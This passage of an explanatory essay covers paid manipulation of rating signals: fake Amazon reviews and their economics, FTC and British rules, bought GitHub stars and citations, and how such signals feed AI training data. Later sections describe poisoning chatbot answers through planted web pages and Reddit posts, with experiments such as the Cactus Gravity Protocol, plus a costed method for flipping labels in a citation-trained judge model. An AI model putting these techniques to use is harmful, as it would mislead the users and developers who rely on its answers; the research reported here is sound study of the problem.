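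Since 2004, many recommenders have begun using neural networks and learning from clicks, purchases and viewing time as well as stars. Researchers who study attacks now use computers to search for the fake profiles that will most change a particular system's output, instead of writing profiles by hand. They have shown that newer kinds of recommender can also be manipulated. But the fake profiles in these experiments are simulated and cost nothing, so the results can't show when a real attack would be worth paying for.

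### A refund for five stars

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) tracks sellers who paid for reviews on Amazon. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review", and recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers there between October 2019 and June 2020. On a typical day in 2020 they found about 23 such groups, averaging 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

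A seller posts a picture of the product, and an interested member replies by private message. The seller accepts only people in the United States who have already reviewed other products. To avoid alerting Amazon, the seller tells the buyer which words to search for instead of sending a link. The buyer pays the full price, ideally waits ten days, and then posts a long five-star review with photos. Once the review appears, the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

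Amazon marks the review as a "verified purchase", and it is one. The buyer may never have opened the box.

A seller who refunds a fake reviewer's purchase gets most of the money back from Amazon as payment for the sale. He et al. compare two products that both sell for $25, one of which costs $15 to make and the other, which is better made, $20. A fake review of the first costs its seller $19.37: $15 for the product, $1.64 in sales tax, $0.73 for PayPal's fee and $2 for Amazon's 8% commission. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. A fake review of the better product costs $24.37 and an ordinary sale earns only $3, so its seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Buying reviews is therefore most attractive to sellers whose goods are cheap to make relative to their price. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment.

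It also suggests why sellers in this market buy positive reviews of their own products rather than negative reviews of competitors' products. To buy a negative review, a seller would have to refund the full price of the competitor's product and get none of it back, and any customers the review put off might buy from another competitor.

### Sales during and after a campaign

Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, although a few long ones raised the average to 23 days. In the weeks after recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but products kept their better positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped.

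Sellers also tended to cut prices and buy more advertising at the same time, so the reviews might not have caused the extra sales. The researchers could check this because Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual in mid-March 2020. Sellers of 74 products had started recruiting reviewers at about that time and got little or no increase in reviews, though their prices and advertising changed much as other sellers' did. These products tended to be older and have more reviews than the other 1,307, so He et al. matched the two groups statistically before comparing them.

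The researchers measured Amazon's sales rank, where 1 is the best seller. The unlucky products' rank number rose by about 22%, meaning their sales got worse, while the other products' rank number fell by about 16%. The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later. The comparison group of 74 products is small, but this is much better evidence than the rise in sales alone.

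The study found little support for some economists' argument that fake reviews might do little harm. They reasoned that bought reviews could work like advertising, because a good new product has no reputation and its maker has the most to gain from attracting the first customers. After campaigns ended, sales and ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased. The increase was largest for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after their campaigns ended, more than 20% of these products' new reviews had one star. Some of those customers may have chosen one star to lower an average they thought was too high, but that also suggests that they felt misled.

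Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products in the study, and it seems to have chosen them fairly well. Most had five stars, and they tended to be longer and have more photos than the reviews it kept, as expected of paid reviews. But the deleted reviews had been visible for a mean of over 100 days and a median of 53, so most campaigns were over before the deletions took effect. The sellers could keep what they had earned in the meantime, like J.C. Penney, which lost its Google ranking only after the holidays. Sherry He and colleagues point out that Amazon could also lower these products in its search results, which it did not appear to be doing.

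### Which businesses cheat

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, a site that rates local businesses. They used the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of restaurant reviews, as a proxy for fakes. A restaurant was more likely to have favourable fakes when it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which depend less on Yelp because customers already know them, were less likely to cheat. Restaurants facing more competition received more unfavourable fakes.

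Yelp's filter makes mistakes, so a study based on it may partly reflect the filter's behavior rather than actual review fraud. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting soliciting fake reviews, and the results supported their main findings.

When researchers first saw the Amazon sellers recruiting, the sellers' products had a median of 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 stars, slightly above the 4.2 of competing products, though earlier unobserved campaigns may have inflated that rating. Their sales had been falling, so a seller may cheat because business is bad even when the ratings are good. As on Yelp, almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. Price probably explains the difference in negative reviews between the two sites, since attacking a rival restaurant on Yelp doesn't require buying a meal there.

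### Hiding bad reviews

A shop that runs its own reviews page can raise its ratings without fake reviews by leaving out bad ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, brought its first such case against the clothing retailer Fashion Nova. TIME's *The FTC Says Fashion Nova Suppressed Negative Online Reviews* reports that the retailer's review software published four- and five-star reviews automatically and held the rest for approval. The FTC alleged that hundreds of thousands of the held reviews were never published between 2015 and 2019. Fashion Nova agreed in 2022 to pay $4.2 million, but denied the allegations and blamed a staff shortage during rapid growth.

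The FTC also found that more than 4,500 clients of Yotpo, a company that manages reviews for online shops, automatically published only reviews with four or five stars.

### The American rule and the British ban

Deceptive reviews were already illegal in the United States, but violators often faced no financial penalty. It is hard to prove how much money a fake review cost customers, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of recovering money for them. In explaining its new rule on reviews, the FTC (2024) argued that wrongdoers had little incentive to stop without monetary consequences.

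The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. It bans businesses from:

- writing or selling reviews by people who do not exist or did not have the experience they describe, and from buying reviews that they knew or should have known were false in these ways
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative
- using reviews by managers, staff or their relatives in certain ways without disclosing the connection
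- presenting a site they control as an independent source of reviews of their own products
- suppressing reviews through groundless legal threats or intimidation, or hiding negative ones while implying that the page shows most or all reviews
- selling or buying fake followers, likes, views and similar signs of influence on social media, if they knew or should have known that these were fake.

A star rating with no text counts as a review. A shop may reward customers for reviewing as long as it doesn't require a particular opinion, though it may have to disclose the reward. FTC staff say that brokers who sell fake reviews are liable but that customers who accept refunds are not.

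Courts can impose a penalty of up to $53,088 for each knowing violation, a figure Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) still listed in October 2026. If a court treated each review as a separate violation, a seller who bought 50 would risk about $2.65 million. Even a 1% chance of paying that much would cost more, on average, than the reviews themselves. But the penalty deters only sellers whom an American court can reach. He et al. used trademark records to trace the sellers of about 70% of the products in their study, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

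Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned writing or commissioning fake reviews since April 2025. It also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The American rule has no such requirement, so a shop that merely hosts reviews need not investigate them. The British approach seems better suited to the problem, because the site holds most of the evidence. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025 it used older legislation to obtain formal undertakings from Google and Amazon to do more against fake reviews.

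### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The FTC waited over a year before using its rule in public. On 22 December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* reports that the companies had five days to confirm in writing that they had fixed the problems. The letters were based on consumer complaints and information from the companies, and were not formal findings that anyone had broken the rule.

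A far larger case followed in November 2026, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle a complaint. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026), the complaint alleges that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing phrases such as "as pictured", but put one- to three-star reviews with similar wording through extra screening that could delay or block them. It also alleges that Shein suppressed reviews of items that customers had returned, and those reviews are presumably among the most useful.

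The $100 million settlement also covers late deliveries, customer service and claims about suppliers and cotton, so it does not measure what hidden reviews cost. Shein did not admit liability. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping and product reviews*, a federal judge must still approve the deal, which would bar Shein from suppressing reviews because they are negative.

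### Would the rules cover votes about AI models?

The American rule was written for shopping and does not mention rankings of AI models or the labels used to train them, so whether it applies to either has to be inferred.

Paying people to vote for a particular chatbot on a site such as Arena looks most like the banned practice of buying positive reviews. But the rule defines a review as a consumer's evaluation that a website publishes. Arena users evaluate products, but the public mainly sees a ranking calculated from their votes. A court might decide that a vote is similar enough to a rating without words to count as a review, or that it is not a published review because nobody can read it.

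If votes count as reviews, votes cast by software would probably break the rule because they falsely represent that a voter exists. The rule is harder to apply to a real person who votes for the worse answer. FTC staff say that the ban on false reviews covers lies about what happened when someone used a product, not lies about whether they liked it. Someone who read both answers and dishonestly picked one has lied only about their opinion. The ban on fake followers and likes probably doesn't cover that vote either, because it concerns influence on social media. It might apply more easily to some of the stars and upvotes that people buy on code-sharing sites and forums.

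Preference labels that annotators submit privately to a developer seem to fall outside the rule. A developer that advertised a rank it had obtained through false votes could still face a case under the general American ban on deceptive business practices, but the new rule's penalties would not apply. In Britain, too, the answer would probably depend on whether a vote counts as a consumer review.

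### Reviews written by AI

The FTC's rule covers fake reviews written by AI, but the agency has become more lenient towards companies that supply the tools. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering to generate reviews. It cancelled that order on the same day it sent the ten warning letters. According to Mondaq's *FTC Updates (December 22)* (2025), the agency concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. A business that uses such a tool to write reviews from invented customers is still liable.

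It is hard to measure how many reviews AI now writes, partly because honest customers also use chatbots to tidy up their sentences. Costs in the Amazon market suggest that AI changes some sites more than others. In the $25 example, nearly all of the $19.37 goes on the product and fees, so getting the text for free saves the seller very little. On a site that accepts reviews without a purchase, writing is a much larger part of the cost. Filters have also relied on poor English to spot reviews by low-paid workers, and AI removes that clue.

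Shopping assistants give bought reviews another way to influence customers. When Amazon introduced its assistant Rufus in 2024, it said it had trained the system on customer reviews and its product catalogue. A false claim that a kettle is quiet might then reach a shopper in the assistant's answer, without the reviewer's name or the suspicious row of five-star reviews around it. Deleting the review 100 days later might not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

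## Citations, GitHub stars and upvotes for sale

AI developers have also used counts that other sites display for human readers, including upvotes on Reddit, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and citations of academic papers. People can buy all three. Most buyers want to impress customers, employers or investors and are probably not thinking about AI, but a developer who uses the counts still ends up including the bought upvotes, stars and citations.

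### Two votes for a place in the training data

By 2019 anyone could download billions of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive, but much of the text was junk. Radford, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, that sorting a full copy of the web by hand would be exceptionally expensive. Reddit's users had already done some of the sorting for free by voting on links, so OpenAI treated a score of at least three karma as a rough sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

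This produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia pages and some other material, OpenAI had just over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which it called WebText. The largest model trained on it beat the best previous results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, without training on any of them. Other researchers soon built a public imitation called OpenWebText, which used almost the same karma threshold, according to *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models* (2019).

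Anyone with two spare accounts could reach WebText's threshold of three karma, because a Reddit post starts with one point from its own author. Further votes gave a link no extra weight. A cheat who wanted more influence would have needed to get more pages included, and even a thousand would have made up only about 0.01% of WebText's documents.

Probably no one bought votes to get links into WebText, because its newest links dated from December 2017 and OpenAI did not describe the filter until February 2019. But people were already promoting links on Reddit for commercial reasons, and the filter counted their votes like any others. OpenAI's description of the dataset mentions no check for bought votes, so any effect they had on GPT-2 is unknown.

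Developers soon wanted far more text than Reddit's users had linked to. In 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) to recognise pages that resembled WebText and a few other trusted collections. It then used the classifier to select pages from Common Crawl for GPT-3. Two large open datasets from 2024 were also filtered with classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's was trained on a language model's scores of sample pages for educational value. DataComp-LM's was trained partly on high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The leading companies publish little about the filters they use now.

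With a classifier of this kind, upvotes can still influence which sort of writing a developer prefers, but buying two votes for a page no longer gets it into the training data. Its author has to make the text resemble what the classifier learned from.

### Six million suspected stars

GitHub hosts open-source software in projects called repositories. Its users can star a repository to bookmark it or show appreciation. In a survey reported in *What's in a GitHub Star?* (Borges and Valente, 2018), 73% of developers said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Some investors also look at stars when they judge a start-up, and some programmers want them for their CVs.

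*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (Hao He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of fake stars. The team searched Google for sellers in July 2024 and found prices from $0.10 to about $2 a star, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. One seller offered 50 stars for $6 and promised delivery within hours. Other people trade stars in online groups or give gifts to anyone who stars their project. GitHub forbids all of these practices.

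The team built a tool called StarScout and ran it on public records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. It looks for two patterns. In the first, an account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day and is never active again. Some real people do this too, so StarScout counts the pattern only when at least 50 such accounts starred the same repository.

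The second pattern is a group of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at about the same time. StarScout looks for groups of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories in which each repository got stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Sellers find this pattern hard to avoid because they reuse accounts and promise fast delivery. The method comes from Facebook, which used it to find fake likes.

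StarScout flagged about six million stars in 26,254 repositories. Many of those repositories probably hadn't bought any stars, since sellers' accounts also star famous projects to look normal. Hao He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if it got more than 50 suspected stars in a single month, those stars made up over half of that month's stars, and suspected stars exceeded 10% of its total. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

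There is no direct way to confirm that a star was bought, so the team checked StarScout's results indirectly in two ways. StarScout found 81% of the repositories in a malware network that security researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, about 90% of the repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The second check is weaker because GitHub may have deleted many of those repositories for carrying malware, regardless of their stars. StarScout's results are good enough to describe the market, but not to prove that a particular project bought stars.

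Most of the campaigns seem to have promoted malicious software. The deleted repositories often had names that suggested pirated programs, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. Of all the repositories with campaigns, 84% were active for less than ten days. In the team's sample of those still online, spam and malware were the most common type, followed by AI projects, many of which were start-ups' products or code for academic papers. Campaigns surged in 2024, and in July almost 17% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars had run one.

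Fake stars were followed by only a small, brief rise in real ones. According to the team's statistical model, doubling the fake stars a repository got in one month went with about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after, while doubling its real stars went with about 29% more the next month. After two months, the relationship between fake and real stars turned slightly negative. These are only correlations, and the later decline might occur because short-sighted owners both buy stars and neglect their software. Some buyers also don't need real stars. A boost that lasts two months may be enough for a founder who needs an impressive number for a meeting with investors next week.

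### Filtering code by stars

Several developers of code-writing models had built datasets from starred repositories, assuming that stars would identify good code. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *SantaCoder*, for the open research project BigCode. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on Python, Java and JavaScript code, then trained it again only on files from repositories with at least five stars. The filter cut the data from 268 gigabytes to about 83.

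The filtered model did worse on every measure. In one test, the model had 100 attempts to write a function that matched a description. The share of problems solved fell by three to six percentage points, depending on the language. In another test, the model had to reproduce the exact line that had been removed from a working function. The success rate fell from 64% to 54% in Java, from 61% to 57% in JavaScript and from 42% to 37% in Python.

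Having less data could explain some of this. But the filtered model fell behind early in training, probably before its data began to repeat, so Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that data quality also mattered. Stars mostly show that people noticed a project or found it useful, and few of those people have read its code. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. I suspect that small, ordinary programs help a model learn small, ordinary tasks, but the experiment did not test that.

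None of this involved fraud, so stars were a poor guide to code quality even when they were genuine. Bought stars could make a star filter even less reliable. Hao He and colleagues describe a repository that posed as a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency, and at least 109 of its 111 stars were probably fake. It would easily have passed a filter requiring five stars. Most repositories like it vanish within days, so a dataset collected at any one time would contain few of them, and neither team tested whether fake stars had changed a model. Developers can easily remove the incentive by not filtering on stars, since nobody would then need to buy them to get code into training data. BigCode left the star filter out of its final model, and the model was better as a result.

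### Fifty citations for $300

Universities count citations when they hire and promote people. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of staff at ten leading universities. Most of those who replied considered citation counts when evaluating a candidate, and over 60% of these took the counts mainly from Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work. The researchers sent more than 30,000 emails and only 574 people replied, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

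The researchers then invented a scientist at an invented university. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news under this person's name, with references only to one another, and uploaded them to three sites that host papers without peer review. The scientist soon had 380 citations on Google Scholar and ranked 36th in the world among researchers who listed "Fake News" as an interest. Some of the citations were to papers that did not exist. One site deleted the papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting the citations in them.

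These citations cost nothing. To find out whether it could buy citations in other people's papers, the team contacted a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The company charged $300 for 50 citations or $500 for 100. The team paid $300 and sent it ten of the invented scientist's papers to be cited. Within 40 days, five new papers had cited them 50 times in total. Four of the five appeared in the same special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry.

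Two of the five papers never cited anything from their reference lists in the text. The five also cited other authors in bulk, and those authors were presumably customers too. Ibrahim and colleagues examined the journal's other papers from the first half of 2023 and found 11 authors with suspicious blocks of citations. Eight papers all cited the same 33 works by one of these authors.

Citations delivered in bulk leave a trace, which the team proposed measuring with the c²-index. An author has a c²-index of 20 if 20 papers each cite them at least 20 times. Some Nobel laureates score over 40 because other scientists often cite many of their papers together. The team therefore multiplied the index by the share of the author's citations that come from those papers. An author with an index of 40 and a share of 10% gets an adjusted score of 4. No Nobel laureate had an adjusted score above 2, while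 485 scientists in a database of over 200 million papers scored at least 5. All four of the scientists the team checked who had been involved in public scandals also scored at least 5. A high score is a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that anyone paid for citations.

Richardson (2025) complained in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* that Google Scholar appeared to have done nothing about the problem over a year later. By then, other pranksters had made a cat called Larry a cited author on the site.

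### Paper mills and citation rings

Many of the citations for sale come from paper mills, companies that fabricate academic papers and sell them to researchers who need publications. Mills are suspected of producing over 400,000 papers in the past 20 years, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, and they often cite their own work. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* refers to an analysis of 416 retracted papers, over 90% of which came from three mills that cited one another heavily.

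Paper mills have also used citations as bribes. *Fake publications in biomedical science* reports that mills offered to cite editors' journals in other fabricated papers if the editors published the mills' work. According to *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from ALPSP, an association of academic publishers, some mills are turning from selling papers to selling citations, in packages of 10, 25 or 50, now that researchers can get AI to write papers for them.

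It can be hard to tell who ordered a citation. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes fake papers that seem designed to raise certain researchers' citation counts. Nobody knows who uploaded them, and the researchers who gained the most deny involvement and say they reported the papers themselves. A university that punished everyone with suspicious citations would risk punishing innocent researchers, because anyone can create citations to someone else's work. Google had the same problem with bad links, which anyone can point at someone else's site.

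### Citations as a reward

Until recently, a false citation could mislead a hiring committee but was unlikely to affect how an AI model judged research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) turned citations into a training signal. Its method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, replaces the judgments of RLHF's paid annotators with scientists' citations.

The researchers began with 2.1 million papers and paired those from the same subfield and about the same date. They treated the paper with more citations in each pair as the better one. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count, which left 720,341 pairs.

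The first model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons about them and picks one. Its reward is 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads a paper and proposes several ideas for follow-up research. Scientific Judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins.

Training raised the larger Judge's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7% on pairs of papers it had not seen. An answer counted as correct only if the Judge picked the same paper when the order was reversed, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training, scored 81.6%. The Judge did about as well on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended.

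The evidence for Scientific Thinker is weaker. A panel of three language models preferred the larger Thinker's ideas to those of the same model before training 81.5% of the time. But when Tong and colleagues trained it with an ordinary model as the judge, one that hadn't been trained on citations, the figure was 73%, so the citations account for only a modest part of the improvement. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so it is unclear whether the ideas were any good.

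### The price of a false label

The study did not test the effect of bought citations, but its rule for choosing pairs can be used to calculate how many it would take to create a false label. Suppose paper A has 10 citations and paper B has 20. The gap is 10, or 50% of the higher count, so the pair teaches the Judge that B is better. Buying three citations for A would shrink the gap to seven, which is too small for the pair to stay in the data. Buying 19 would give A 29 citations and reverse the label. At $6 per citation, removing the pair would cost $18 and reversing its label would cost $114.

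In practice, sellers spread citations over several papers. The invented scientist's ten papers got five citations each, too few for any of them to count as ahead of a rival that started with the same number. Spread the same way, the $500 package would give each paper ten, enough to put it ahead if both had started with up to 23 citations. If both had started with 1,000, one would need 429 more. As with votes and reviews, the order of obscure competitors is by far the easiest to change.

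Changing the Judge's general preferences would cost much more. Falsifying the labels of 1% of the pairs, at eight citations and $48 a pair, would cost about $346,000. It would be cheaper in small fields. Economics, statistics, quantitative biology and a few other subjects together supplied only 14,203 pairs, and falsifying 1% of those would cost about $6,800. A paper can appear in more than one pair, which would reduce both figures. Researchers already buy citations to advance their careers, and this can mislead a model even if nobody pays for that purpose.

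Scattered purchases of citations might do little harm, since the Judge's input is only titles and abstracts and it cannot learn much from false labels on papers that have nothing in common. Paper mills are more worrying because they have often written papers from templates, so their customers' abstracts may share phrases and topics. If those papers also have bought citations, the Judge could learn to prefer that kind of abstract, and the Thinker could then learn to propose that kind of research.

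Some evidence suggests that this has not happened on a large scale. The larger Judge also predicted, with 88.5% accuracy, which of two submissions to a machine-learning conference peer reviewers had scored higher, and citation sellers do not supply those scores. The test was fairly easy, though, because it mostly compared some of the best-rated submissions with some of the worst. Tong and colleagues also found that training still helped when both papers were by the same academic. That rules out simple favouritism towards famous authors, but an author could still have bought citations for only one of the two papers.

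A developer who counted only citations in a selective index such as Scopus, which covers only journals that a board has approved, would exclude most of the cheapest fakes but also lose many honest citations. When Ibrahim and colleagues looked up five suspicious authors in Scopus, 96% of the citations from their best year were missing, compared with 43% for similar authors with normal records. Some paid citations would still get through, since the company that sold the 50 citations claimed to have access to 14 journals in Scopus. Developers could also limit how much any one citing paper can add to an author's total, which would make bulk orders less effective.

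Other researchers train models on signals besides citations, such as publication decisions and experts' comparisons of research proposals. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) uses scientific evidence that emerged after a proposal to teach a model how to assess it. Such evidence is probably harder to buy than a citation, but it takes time to appear. The study also found that individual researchers' taste can differ greatly from the wider population's judgment, so even a citation count that nobody has manipulated may be a poor guide to what a particular scientist should work on.

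## Web pages written to change chatbot answers

Buying stars or citations raises a number that an AI developer may use later. People can also write the text that a chatbot draws on. If several web pages describe a hot tub as the best for back pain, a chatbot may treat the praise as evidence, much as a search engine treats a link, and repeat it to someone who asks which hot tub to buy.

### Two routes to an answer

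The first route is retrieval. When a user asks a question, the chatbot's software searches the web, picks some of the results and gives their text to the language model. The model then writes an answer from that text, often with links. A page can affect answers within hours of going online, without any change to the model, and its influence should fade once the search system drops it.

The second route is training, in which a developer copies the page into the text that a new model learns from, and the page very slightly changes the model. This usually takes months, and the page must first get past the developer's filters. But the effect doesn't depend on a search, and deleting the page doesn't remove its effect from models that have already learned from it. Only this route makes the page a training signal, though most of the evidence from 2026 concerns retrieval.

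Timing often shows whether a claim reached a chatbot through retrieval or training. If a chatbot repeats a claim the day after somebody publishes it, the claim almost certainly came through retrieval, because developers don't retrain and release large models overnight. An answer that links to the page is also good evidence of retrieval.

When a planted claim takes weeks to appear in a chatbot's answers, it can be unclear whether the chatbot retrieved it or learned it in training. In 2024 the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team, who had nothing to sell, invented a skin disease called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a site for papers without peer review. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* summarises the journal *Nature*'s account of what followed. Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real. That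 is quick for training, so retrieval is more likely, but later models may also have learned from the studies. Other researchers had begun to cite the fake studies in peer-reviewed papers, so the disease also appeared on pages that the team had not written.

### The trade in chatbot recommendations

For decades, companies have paid consultants to make their pages rank higher in search results, a service called search engine optimisation (SEO). Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the equivalent for chatbot answers, and some SEO firms now sell both. Christopher Mims of *The Wall Street Journal* described the business in a January 2026 article that Mint republished.

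One of the sellers is Evan Bailyn, the head of First Page Sage, which began as an SEO firm. Many of its clients are fairly obscure companies with specialised products, such as industrial fittings or hot tubs. The firm puts a statement praising a client on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. A hot tub company that wants chatbots to recommend it for sciatica might appear on several of these sites as the highest-rated for sciatica. Spammers used the same kind of exchange to raise their PageRank, by agreeing to link to one another's pages.

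Bailyn said that Google had supplied 90% of referral traffic (visits that start from a link on another site or app) a year earlier, and that 44% of his clients' referrals now came from AI. Those clients hired him to increase that share, so the figure is weak evidence about other companies. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, counted more than 230 million visits from chatbot links in September 2025, three times as many as a year before. Visitors from ChatGPT also tended to stay longer than those from Google and were more likely to complete a transaction. Aleyda Solis, who runs another optimisation agency, thinks these counts are too low, because people often read a recommendation in a chatbot and then go to Amazon to buy the product.

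In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found 13 providers, eight of them in the Chinese market. Most of these firms monitor what chatbots say about a brand and rewrite the client's pages. Some also post material on other sites. Advertised entry prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in the Chinese one.

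OpenAI told Mims that ChatGPT uses its own search index, outside search services and licensed data, and that it works to detect low-credibility sources and covert influence. Google replied that its AI features rely on ranking systems that it has spent years protecting against tricks such as keyword stuffing. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* reports that Google told the BBC its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were "99% spam-free". That figure depends on what Google counts as spam, which may not include a polite blog post by a real company. Even if the figure is right, the remaining 1% is unlikely to be spread evenly, since people plant pages where there is money to be made.

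GEO does not always work. One of Bailyn's clients wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China, but major news outlets had already reported where it came from, and Bailyn could not compete with them. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Mims that chatbots are easier to influence on subjects they have less information about. Similarly, false votes have the most effect where there are few honest ones.

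### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how little effort it takes to change chatbot answers. He published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited a made-up contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that within 24 hours both Google and ChatGPT were giving his ranking to people who asked about the subject. He also invented some traffic police who were good with hula hoops, and his interviewer found them in Google's AI Overview during their conversation.

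The trick relied on retrieval. As Futurism explains, the chatbots searched the web for something their training data did not cover. Nobody else had ranked journalists by hot dogs eaten, so Germain's page had no competition.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider soon published a rival article that ranked her first, but the chatbot she was trying to change still named Germain as champion. By then several other pages had mentioned his ranking, including his own BBC article, in which he said it was false. Germain thinks those pages gave him the advantage. If he is right, debunking a false claim can strengthen it in a search system that responds to how often the claim appears but not to what the pages say about it.

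Germain says he found the same method used on serious subjects. Answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and some financial advice came from sponsored content. He also mentions research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, it cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first. People who see such a list on the company's own site can tell who wrote it and discount it. A chatbot's answer may include a link to the site, but Germain says that people click on such links much less than on ordinary search results.

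Companies have good reason to write these lists. In December 2025 the marketing firm Ahrefs asked ChatGPT for recommendations, and BGR reports that ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time. Of the more than 1,000 blog posts it cited, nearly 80% had been updated that year. ChatGPT might therefore cite a worse page with a new date over an honest one last updated in 2022.

### Peptide sellers on Reddit

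Sellers can also post where people already discuss their products. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for uses that regulators have not approved. The moderators said companies were using the forum to influence AI search engines, which increasingly take answers from Reddit. Koebler (2026) reported the ban for the technology site 404 Media in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

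The moderators were describing retrieval, but developers also train models on Reddit text, so the same posts could affect chatbots through both retrieval and training. Moderators can recognise spam, but they cannot observe how a chatbot produces its answers, and their announcement is not evidence that any answer changed. The clearest effect was on the forum's members, who can no longer start honest discussions of these drugs there. Later in June, Koebler covered research in which planting 13 words on a site like Reddit was enough to make AI agents that retrieved the text produce spam fairly consistently.

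### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the most careful test of this method. In October 2026, Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* brought it to marketers' attention.

To find out where to post, the researchers first put 120 questions to ten AI search tools in March 2026 and recorded 17,211 links to 6,356 sites. Each tool favoured certain sites. Twenty sites supplied 70.8% of the links from Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek. Of each tool's ten most-cited sites, six to ten let ordinary people publish.

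The researchers then invented a space engineering technique called the Cactus Gravity Protocol and checked that none of the tools could give a substantial answer about it. In April they posted one article about it on each of nine sites that the tools often cited. The articles contained planted details, such as a 94.7% reduction in bubbles in fuel tanks, so that the researchers could recognise their material in an answer. They asked every tool the same five questions about the protocol each day for a week.

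Eight of the ten tools linked to the articles. The table counts answers from the first day on which each tool did so.

| Tool | Answers that linked to an article | Answers with a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Grok | 30 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Doubao | 30 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Kimi | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wenxin | 16 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Google AI | 15 of 33 | 2 of 33 |
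| Perplexity | 13 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| ChatGPT | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Qwen and DeepSeek never linked to the articles. A link does little for an advertiser if the answer leaves out the claim. Perplexity linked to the articles in more than a third of its answers without repeating any of the planted details.

After eleven days the researchers deleted everything they had posted. Links became less frequent, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles four days later. The search systems had probably kept old copies, so a lag like this doesn't mean that a model had learned the material.

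### The topics that mostly failed

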